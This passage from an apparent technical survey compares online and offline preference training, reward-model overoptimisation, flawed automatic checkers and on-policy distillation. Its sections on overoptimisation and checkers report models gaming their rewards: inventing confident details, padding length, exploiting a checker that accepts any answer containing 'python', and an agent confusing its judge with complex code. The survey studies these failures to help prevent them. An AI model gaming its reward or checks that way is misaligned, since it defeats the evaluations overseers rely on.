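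One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, every pair from an online run was saved and used for offline training. Using the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. In random order, the results were little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chat Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding that a little lag is safe. So the dataset has to include useful pairs, and the model has to train on them at about the time when it would write such responses itself.

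Offline training on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained the starting model offline on pairs in which the finished online model had written both responses. The starting model improved only slightly and remained far worse than the online model. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the starting model. Comparisons between two excellent responses may be of little use to a model that would write neither, since they don't show what is wrong with its current answers.

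The offline models did learn to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, as their loss trains them to do. This ability can be measured by comparing the two responses' log ratios in the DPO margin. By this measure, offline training raised accuracy on the dataset's pairs to between 60% and 70%, while the online models stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online models wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, higher accuracy was not associated with better responses.

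All the runs also lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses, most steeply in offline training. DPO and IPO can increase the margin between preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Tajwar and colleagues saw both probabilities fall with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained on more distinct pairs became more likely to produce the preferred responses and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

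The order of the pairs mattered less when Tang and colleagues used a loss that trains only on the better response in each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but the shuffled online data did about as well as the online run. With IPO, shuffled data also worked better as models grew, up to 11 billion parameters, on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the original offline dataset narrowed more slowly. These models are small by current standards, so the size of the gap may be different in larger ones.

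### What coverage theory adds

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline DPO can fail even when its implied rewards are almost exactly right on the data. In their example, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses, and DPO's implied reward is too low by the same small amount e for both. DPO therefore ranks the two correctly, but the model gives each only exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the model produces the third response 63% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because the reference policy never produces that response.

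Their general results use coverage, which they measure by the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) that a policy can reach. A smaller ratio means better coverage. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on responses from the reference policy, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

C √ε.

For DPO, C is the largest ratio over all policies, so the reference must give a reasonable probability to every possible response. For RLHF, C is the largest ratio over only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. RLHF can enforce this limit because it measures the divergence on the policy's own responses.

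The theorem explains why online training can do better, but it doesn't predict by how much. For 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, DPO's C is greater than 10^2,300, because there are more than that many possible responses and some must be extremely unlikely. Song and colleagues point out that RLHF's C can also be very large. The theorem also doesn't account for Tang and colleagues' shuffling result, because it concerns how well the final rewards fit, not the order in which the model learned them.

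Neural networks do better than this worst case because they generalize from one response to another. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie on a line, so that whatever makes the second more likely than the first also makes the third more likely than the second. All three begin at 33%, and the data contain only a preference for the second over the first. Training might move the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, so that both responses in the data become less likely, including the preferred one. This is the right outcome if the third response is the best, but training on the same data could produce it even if the third were the worst.

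Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) keeps the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new samples from the current model. These samples need no labels. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
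| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Some of the benefit of on-policy sampling therefore comes from measuring how far the model's own responses have moved from the reference model's, which requires no new comparisons. This is probably not the whole benefit, because HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which also scores the new samples.

### Iterative DPO and the choice of comparison

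Most later work tried to keep DPO's simple loss while generating new preference pairs during training. Iterative DPO repeats the loop of sampling, scoring and training described earlier, but uses the DPO loss on labelled pairs instead of SFT on the best responses.

A developer can compare each new response with another response from the current model or with one from the initial model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the initial model's responses soon become too weak for useful comparisons. Suppose the current model can write responses with rewards of 5 and 6, and the initial model's response has a reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two new responses beat the old one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling them apart by two standard errors would take about 2,000 comparisons of each with the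 old response. If the two new responses are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

Chen and colleagues tested both options with iterative DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Source of each pair | Win rate against the initial model, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
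| Both from the current model | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| One from the current model, one from the initial model | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

(The paper's own table has the two third-round rewards the other way round, but its text and main results support the order given here.)

Training on pairs drawn wholly from the current model kept raising the reward. Chen and colleagues say that the mixed pairs taught the model to beat its initial version but not to improve any further. However, the reward still rose by 1.46 with the mixed pairs, a little under half as much as with the current model's own pairs, so it is fairer to say that improvement slowed than that it stopped. The win rates show little of this difference because both models already beat the initial one nearly every time.

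As a compromise, SE-POPO compares new responses with those of a fixed earlier model, which it periodically replaces with the latest one. The number of comparisons it needs provably grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas the proven bounds for earlier methods grow exponentially. The practical gain was smaller, with a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts like those used in training, compared with 72.4% for iterative DPO. SE-POPO also adds a bonus for exploring, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice of comparison model.

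### When other models' pairs work better

If a weak model's own responses are all poor, comparing them teaches it little about what a good response looks like. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either fixed pairs of responses written by various other models or new pairs written by the model being trained. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

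| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, the strongest of the three, gained more from pairs of its own responses in every case. Phi-2 always did better with fixed pairs, though the differences were small. Zephyr did best when it started with fixed pairs and then switched to its own, scoring 14 points higher than with two rounds of its own pairs.

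Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, then good responses to refine what it already does. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than the fixed pairs but less varied.

| Pairs used for Zephyr | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after fixed pairs |
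|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from various models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3's | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Llama 3's pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but their value changed between rounds much as the value of Zephyr's own pairs did. Some of the apparent benefit of on-policy data in the second round may therefore come from better data. Zephyr's own pairs still gave the largest gain, by about four points.

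These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found that on-policy sampling helped most when the best responses were rare. The difference may depend on whether the model can reach the best responses gradually. A model that should write shorter responses can learn from any pair of its own responses in which one is shorter. A model that hardly ever gives a competent answer can't improve in small steps like this, but other models' responses can provide examples of what it lacks.

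Sun and colleagues propose that, before each round, a developer check how often the preference model rates the model's own responses above the fixed ones. If the figure is above 50%, the developer trains on the model's own pairs, and if it is below 50%, on the fixed pairs. Llama 3 started at 62% and Phi-2 at 23%. Zephyr started at 40% and rose to 66% after a round on fixed pairs, so the rule would have chosen fixed pairs first and then Zephyr's own, which was the best order for it.

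The rule failed once with DPO on these three models. After a round on its own pairs, Zephyr scored 58%, but it then gained 8.5 points from fixed pairs and only 5.5 from its own. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the fixed ones after an adjustment for length. The unadjusted score may therefore have been higher because Zephyr's responses were longer. In further tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B scored below 50% throughout and did better with fixed pairs, as the rule predicts, but both remained very weak.

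### A test with another model's responses

In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested the source of preference pairs in seven European languages. They had a model write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. The highest-scoring response was preferred, and the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score was rejected. They trained on these fixed pairs with DPO. To test whether a model needs pairs of its own responses, they trained EuroLLM-9B on responses written by aya-3B, a smaller model.

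Averaging their results over the seven languages gives the following changes in EuroLLM-9B's benchmark score when it trained on all the languages together.

| Training method | EuroLLM-9B's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but their evidence is weak for DPO. The average difference is 0.2 points, and aya-3B's pairs did better in Danish and did less damage in Italian. The researchers also attribute the difference to the source of the data and not its quality, but aya-3B is the weaker model and the only outside source they tried, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of source from that of quality.

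The source of the responses mattered far more for SFT than for DPO. This is consistent with the two losses, since SFT trains the model to copy the other model's responses whole, while DPO trains it on the differences between them. But SFT also used a learning rate 40 times as high, which would have moved the model further towards the responses it was copying.

Zhang and colleagues also compared fixed pairs from the starting model with pairs renewed during training, in Danish only. The fixed pairs raised the score by about 0.6 points, while the renewed pairs left it within 0.2 points of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on renewed pairs exploited errors in the reward model, but those runs also used only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they describe the result as suggestive. The fixed pairs were the starting model's own responses, much like the pairs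 Tang and colleagues had found hard to beat in offline training.

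## Do reward estimates stay valid as the model changes?

In most of the preference experiments above, researchers drew new responses as the policy changed but scored them with a fixed reward model. A reward model learns from comparisons of particular responses, often written by an early version of the policy, so it can also go out of date and give some of the current policy's responses the wrong scores. Stale responses cause a different error, because the developer averages correct scores over responses that don't represent the current policy's output.

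### Sampling error and scoring error

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the score from a reward model, on the same scale. The average score of n fresh responses estimates E_{y∼π_θ}[r̂(x, y)] with a standard error of σ/√n. The developer wants the true expected reward J(θ), which differs from that quantity by

J(θ) − E_{y∼π_θ}[r̂(x, y)] = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)].

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so more samples don't reduce this error. Importance weights don't reduce it either, because they correct the proportions of the responses but don't change their scores.

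Suppose the true reward is r = u(6 − u)/5, where u is an answer's length in hundreds of words. This reward is highest at 300 words. The old policy wrote answers of 100 and 200 words equally often. The reward model was trained on comparisons of these answers and gives longer answers higher scores, with r̂ = 0.4 + 0.6u.

| Length of answer | True reward | Learned score | True minus learned |
|---|---|---|---|
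| 100 words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 300 words | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| 400 words | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 500 words | 1.0 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 600 words | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

As training lengthens the answers, the learned score keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. At 500 words, the true reward is below the old policy's average of 1.3, yet the reward model's average score over a million fresh answers of that length would be 3.4. Comparing a 300-word answer with a 500-word one would reveal the error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the shorter answer 69% of the time, while the reward model predicts 23%. Testing the reward model on more of the old policy's answers would not reveal the error, because it scores those perfectly.

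### Why optimisation finds overrated responses

A policy that changed at random would run into underrated responses as well as overrated ones. Training favours high scores, so overrated responses become more common, as in the earlier example of confident-sounding wrong answers. Let e = r̂ − r be the amount by which a response is overrated, and suppose training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(a r̂) and rescales. As a increases, the averages under the policy change at these rates:

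- learned score: Var(r̂)
- overrating: Var(e) + Cov(e, r)
- true reward: Var(r) + Cov(e, r)

If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, the covariance is zero and all three averages rise. The average score then rises more than the average true reward, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of n noisy scores. The average true reward falls only if Cov(e, r) is below −Var(r), which requires the overrated responses to be mostly bad. In the length example, this happens beyond 300 words, where each extra word raises the score and lowers the true reward.

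### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned score. Human labels would have cost too much, so a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model determined the preferred response in 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

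The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d.

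Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same damage, so a safe limit for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

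Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, rather than to noise alone. They reason that if quality and the proxy's errors are both normally distributed, and the errors are independent of quality, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

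### How far old comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

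σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, under these assumptions, give no information about any others. The policy can at best choose the best relevant response among those compared, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training proxies on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but adding comparisons clearly brings diminishing returns. √(log M) grows by only about a quarter as M increases from 3,000 to 300,000.

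Every pair in these experiments came from one fixed policy, and the theorem assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose pairs. The theorem's limit therefore doesn't apply to comparisons sampled from the policy as it changes.

Tests on old responses also fail to show which errors a policy will exploit. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same pool of comparisons. They used less data for the Qwen model so that both reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained small Qwen and Llama policies against each reward model, with two eight-billion-parameter reward models as the gold standard. The table shows how much of the gain in learned score had no matching gain in gold reward, and how the policies handled factual questions and questions about things that don't exist.

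| Policy | Reward model | Score gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

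Two equally accurate reward models thus produced nearly opposite faults. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama reward model gave higher scores to advice on how to look things up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a related result in which reward models did better on validation tasks when they reasoned before scoring, but the advantage often disappeared or reversed when a policy trained against them.

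Gold reward in these runs levelled off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and gold reward did fall slightly when they weakened the penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy moves

Anthropic was already refreshing its comparison data in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. The test probably understates the problem, since both halves contained the same kinds of response and the two reward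 models could share errors.

Bai and colleagues suspected that the reward models had seen too few high-scoring responses. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly every week. To test whether newer data helped even without more of it, they compared two 52-billion-parameter runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only comparisons of early models' responses, while the other used an equal mix of those, comparisons of responses selected by an earlier reward model, and comparisons of responses from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The gain can't come from extra data, but it may come partly from the mixture's responses being better, as well as from their being closer to the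 current policy's.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of repeated refreshing. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing therefore adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each round adds less than the one before.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most settings eight times.

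With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept their gold scores above zero even at high divergence. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so newer comparisons helped without any increase in data. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. No run used 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage of pooling came from having more data.

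Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and some overoptimisation remained. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but this worked badly in practice. Policies trained this way, with a sample of comparisons from every round, never recovered from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues recommend restarting from the original model, though this gives up some of the progress that further training could make.

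### When new comparisons are not enough

New comparisons help most when the policy has moved beyond the responses that the reward model was trained on and the reward model can represent what people prefer among the new ones. In the length example, suppose the developer discards the old comparisons and collects new ones only between 500- and 600-word answers. A reward model that can learn only a straight line then always gives shorter answers higher scores, so it ranks a 100-word answer above a 300-word one. Keeping an equal number of old comparisons makes the line less steep, but it still slopes downwards because people prefer 500 words to 600 more strongly than they prefer 200 to 100. A reward model that can learn a quadratic curve would place the peak at 300 words when trained on the same two sets of comparisons.

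In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that refreshing the reward model can even reinforce errors, because the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. They propose a correction that accounts for the policy's influence on later reward models. In a test with a one-billion-parameter policy, the practical version of the correction won 55% of decided comparisons against ordinary refreshing, and a version with access to the simulated preferences won 63%. They did not include a run with a fixed reward model, so the test doesn't show that refreshing was worse than keeping it fixed.

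Comparisons also record which response is better but not why. If a policy's better responses share an irrelevant trait, new comparisons may keep rewarding that trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that repeated rounds could not remove such a bias without lowering quality. New labels also can't correct mistakes that the labellers keep making. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't cover this problem because they treat the gold score as the truth.

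Cost also limits repeated human labelling, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls effective but expensive and slow. Checking only some of the current responses is cheaper. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score with the gold reward on a random share of responses and subtracted a penalty for large overestimates. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with heavy penalties barely beat no checks. Their standard run of 600 updates used 307,200 responses, so checking 20% means about 61,000 checks, which is easy for a gold model but a lot of work for people.

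Some methods update the reward model without any new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) takes the current policy's responses, removes ambiguous cases, sorts the rest into good and bad using the reward model's own scores, and retrains the reward model on them. This keeps the training data up to date with the policy, but it provides no outside evidence when a confident score is wrong.

### Errors in automatic checkers

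A program that compares a final answer with the correct one applies the same rule to every response. It has no training data to go out of date, so it need not become less accurate when the model starts writing solutions in an unfamiliar style. This removes much of the risk that rewards become less valid as the model changes, but training can still make wrong responses more common if the rule accepts them.

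Random errors do little harm. If a checker reverses its verdict with probability f, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is 1 − 2f, so correct answers earn more on average as long as f is below one half. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with such errors, describes one in which models could still learn with 40% of verdicts reversed but learned nothing at 50%, although a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

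Errors that a model can trigger at will are far more dangerous. In one experiment in the review, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the model did not exploit it, presumably because honest answers succeeded more often. In another experiment that used a language model as the judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty.

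*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of training with flawed checkers on tasks where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. In every repeat, training with one deliberately flawed checker gave a lower true reward than training with the exact checker, and the difference was significant in most repeats.

Developers can repair a checker once they have seen how it fails. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which confused the language model in the checker. Adding a style check stopped this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such flaws before training, by giving the checker many varied answers and recording the wrong ones it accepts. A policy may still find flaws that this search missed.

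## What changes when a model learns from its own text instead of another's?

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model, called the student, to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. Either model can write the text that the student trains on, and the choice affects both how well the student learns and how much it forgets.

### Exposure bias

SFT on a teacher's text trains the student to predict each token from the teacher's preceding tokens. In use, the student continues from its own tokens. If it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it must then extend a prefix unlike those in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it also arises with text written by people. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between the prefixes a model reaches and the tokens it chooses after them. SFT improves the choice of tokens, but only at prefixes that appear in the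 source's text.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, cite three studies in which exposure bias made generated text worse, and one by He and others arguing that the mismatch may not be critical. Pre-training data includes a lot of text with mistakes, so a flawed prefix may be more familiar to a language model than the exposure-bias argument implies.

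### How errors can grow with length

The worst case is severe. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that copies an expert's decisions over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in situations the expert reaches, the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε_t at step t, and that these rates average ε. Until its first disagreement, the learner stays in situations the expert would reach, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that there is no guarantee, and every remaining step may cost 1. The learner's extra cost is therefore at most

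Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

One mistake can cause many others when a model keeps a running tally of whether a count is odd or even. A slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps. If each slip affected only one answer, the expected number would be 0.1.

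Now suppose the error rate ε refers to situations that the learner itself reaches. Suppose also that if the expert took over after one wrong decision, that decision would add at most u to the total cost. Consider a series of policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Raising t by one changes a single decision, which differs from the expert's with probability ε on average and then costs at most u. Going from pure expert to pure learner takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most

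uTε.

This bound grows in proportion to T if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, since u is then a small constant. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. For text, u is small if the teacher would correct an arithmetic slip in the student's working, and much larger if it would carry on from the wrong number.

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

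1. Train the learner on the expert's decisions.
2. Run the learner and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and go back to step 2.

With unlimited samples per round, about uT rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires an expert who can say what to do in any situation and a single policy that does well on all the collected situations. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, *Super Mario Bros.* and handwriting recognition, so the case for using it on language models depends on analogy and later experiments.

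### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. The student writes a response, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token after the student's prefix, and training moves the student towards the teacher. The usual objective is the reverse KL,

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher) = E_{y∼π_θ} Σ_t log[π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) / π_teacher(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})].

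Each token gets its own score, log π_teacher − log π_θ. In the 17 × 3 example, suppose the student gives "51" and "41" probability 0.5 each, while the teacher gives "51" probability 0.99 and "41" probability 0.01. The score is then +0.68 for "51" and −3.91 for "41".

Agarwal and colleagues studied a general form of this, called generalised knowledge distillation, in 2023. A fraction λ of the training text comes from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset. At each position, the loss compares the teacher's whole next-token distribution with the student's. A developer can therefore calculate the KL divergence in either direction on either kind of text, and can choose the token-level objective independently of the source of the text.

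The students were T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, training on the student's own text improved performance 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school mathematics. On summarization, training on the student's text with 5% of the documents and no human-written summaries gave better results than ordinary distillation on the full dataset. The benefit doesn't depend on reverse KL, since the best divergence varied by task. Reverse KL was best for following instructions, compromises between forward and reverse KL were better for translation, and forward KL worked well on mathematics.

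### Results on a reasoning model

The company Thinking Machines repeated the approach with newer models in *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025. The student is Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT on 400,000 problems with solutions from another reasoning model. The table gives the student's score on the 2024 AIME and the further computation each option needs, in floating-point operations.

| Training | AIME score | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
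|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 problems (starting point) | 60% | – | – |
| SFT on 2 million problems | About 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, about 150 updates | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Thinking Machines put the saving at 9 times if the teacher's solutions already exist and about 30 times if the teacher still has to write them. These ratios leave out the SFT on 400,000 problems that both options begin with. Including it lowers them to about 3.4 and 4.4. The SFT score was also extrapolated.

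The Qwen team measured all of its earlier figures, which Thinking Machines set out to replicate. The model scored 55.0% after SFT. From that baseline, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800.

In both cases, the student first trained on a large amount of text from other models. Reverse KL can only adjust the probability of tokens that the student sometimes writes. If the student has none of the relevant knowledge, the right tokens rarely appear in its text for the teacher to score highly. Thinking Machines therefore use SFT to introduce new behaviour and on-policy distillation to refine it.

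On-policy distillation can score each token only by its own log ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens. In one example, the student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases that lead the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. This works if the teacher assigns a low score where the mistake begins. Otherwise, the scores on later tokens do little to correct it.

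### Statistical limits of reverse-KL distillation

Thinking Machines use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use the teacher's whole distribution. Liu, Wei and Zimmert proved in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (October 2026) that this difference can matter a great deal.

Their student has to be one of a finite set Π of candidate policies, which may not include the teacher. After M sampled responses, they want a guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, of the form

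KL of the chosen student ≤ C_app × (lowest KL in Π) + C_est × log(|Π|/δ)/M,

where KL means the reverse KL over whole responses. C_app measures how closely the chosen student competes with the best one, and C_est determines how many responses it takes.

| Who writes the text | What the teacher reveals at each step | Best possible C_est |
|---|---|---|
| Student or teacher | Its whole distribution | Of order B |
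| Teacher | The probability of the token written | Of order B∞ |
| Student | The probability of the token written | At least of order B∞ m/log(em) |

B limits how much of the KL can come from rare, extreme responses. B∞ is a stricter limit, under which no candidate gives any response more than e^(B∞) times the probability the teacher gives it. m is the smallest of the number of possible tokens, the number of candidates and e^(B∞).

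When the student writes the text and the teacher gives only the probability of each token the student wrote, the number of samples needed can grow almost in proportion to the number of possible tokens. Suppose the teacher nearly always uses one of 1,000 tokens and the student doesn't know which. One response from the teacher shows which token it is. If the student instead guesses tokens and gets the teacher's probability for each, it may guess wrong hundreds of times. This is a worst case, and the problem should be much milder after SFT, when the student already writes most of the tokens the teacher prefers.

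Liu and colleagues also show that training can select the wrong student under common objectives, even when the teacher's full distribution is available. Both DAgger and standard on-policy distillation measure a candidate's loss on text that earlier students wrote. Suppose the current student starts half its responses with a method that the teacher uses 1% of the time, and another candidate uses that method 0.1% of the time. After this opening, the current student's KL from the teacher is 2 and the other candidate's is 6. On the current student's text, the average loss is 2.6 for the current student and 3.0 for the other candidate, so training keeps the current student, even though the other candidate's loss on its own text would be 0.013.

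Liu and colleagues correct for this with importance weights on the prefixes, capped at 1, and also cap the total loss per response. Their algorithm evaluates every candidate separately, which is impossible for a neural network, and they leave practical versions to future work.

With suitable capping, text from the teacher gives as good a guarantee as text from the student. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument for DAgger, because B and B∞ may grow with the length of the response, so errors may still build up. Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which the effect of length depends on how one measures error. If the student can't match the teacher exactly, next-token prediction has a penalty factor that grows with length under the Hellinger distance but stays constant under forward KL.

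### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

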